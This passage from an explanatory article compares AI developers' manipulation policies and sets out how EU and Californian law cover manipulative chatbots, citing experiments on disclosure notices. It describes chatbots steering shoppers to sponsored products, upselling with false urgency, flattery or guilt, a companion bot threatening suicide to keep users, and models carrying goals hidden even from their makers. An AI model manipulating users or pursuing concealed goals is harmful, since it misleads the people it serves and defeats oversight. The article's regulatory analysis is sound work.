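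Google DeepMind's capability threshold concerns how effectively a model can manipulate people (efficacy), while Anthropic's behavioural rule concerns how likely it is to try (propensity). Anthropic's rule covers small everyday cases that fall below Google DeepMind's threshold, but it describes how the company wants the model to behave and cannot guarantee that it will. The rule also does not stop a model from persuading large numbers of people with well-chosen facts.

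### What European and American law covers

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's British experiment, 98 per cent of people recognised the chatbot without a label, so a provider could argue that its chatbot does not need one. The article does not require providers to tell people the chatbot's purpose.

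Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, does address manipulation. It bans an AI system if all of the following are true:

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- these have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- people therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken
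- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

A separate ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation, and it has the same condition about harm. Companies that break either rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act covers manipulation even when it is not hidden. Its preamble includes techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist, a description that fits an anchor that still works after a warning. The Act also does not require that a company intend the harm. These provisions suit chatbots well, because a chatbot can learn a tactic that nobody chose.

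But the condition about significant harm excludes most of the cases in the experiments. The shoppers whom a chatbot talked into choosing sponsored books ended up with books that were no worse on average, so they suffered no significant harm. A companion chatbot that threatens suicide when its user wants to leave is more likely to meet the condition. Many losses fall between these two cases, such as an unnecessary upgrade, which is a small loss for one customer but adds up across millions. European consumer law may be more useful for these small losses, because it already prohibits misleading and aggressive selling without requiring significant harm.

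It is also difficult to prove that a person would have decided differently without the chatbot's steering. One customer's transcript is not enough, because some customers would have bought the upgrade anyway. Comparing randomly assigned groups could show the average effect, and companies that test different versions of their chatbots may already have the data. A regulator would probably have to ask for those test results as well as the transcripts.

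California's older bot law, in force since 2019, is much narrower. It prohibits passing off a bot as human in order to deceive people about the content of a message and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable under this law, so a labelled chatbot could use false urgency, flattery or guilt without breaking it, though other laws against deception might still apply.

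### Requiring companies to disclose a purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr look for a better model in Regulation 2024/900, the EU's rules on political advertising, which require political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. If the sponsor uses personal data to target people, those people must also be told the main criteria and logic behind the selection. The regulation does not govern chatbots, but a similar duty could require a company to state who is behind a chatbot and what it has been instructed to achieve. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, such a notice halved the chatbot's influence.

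A company could misreport its chatbot's purpose. A phone company whose chatbot has a sales target might write that it "helps customers find the right plan", which is vague enough to be true. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. An inspector could compare the notice with the system prompt, but this would miss a goal the model had acquired in training. The company may not know about such a goal either, so it could mislead people even if it published its instructions in full.

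Warnings may also become less effective with repetition. Participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's research and in Orchinik and Rand's saw the notice once, but a real user might see it every day. Research on computer security has found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings, though *AI Watchdog* notes that varying their appearance can slow the decline. Varying the appearance of a notice about a chatbot's purpose would not help much if most chatbots that carried it turned out to be harmless.

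Disclosure could also make honest chatbots less persuasive. In the British experiment, the notice also lowered people's opinion of the campaign. A health service that uses a chatbot to encourage vaccination has a purpose to disclose, just as a casino does, and might lose some of its influence by disclosing it. The warning about political slant that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested made people less likely to give up a mistaken belief.

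A notice might do less harm to an honest service, which would not have ordered its chatbot to conceal its goal. Researchers could test this by comparing the British notice with one from a chatbot that states its aim at the start of the conversation. If people penalised both equally, a disclosure rule would give public bodies a reason to avoid persuasive chatbots, while operators willing to lie about their purpose would keep using them.
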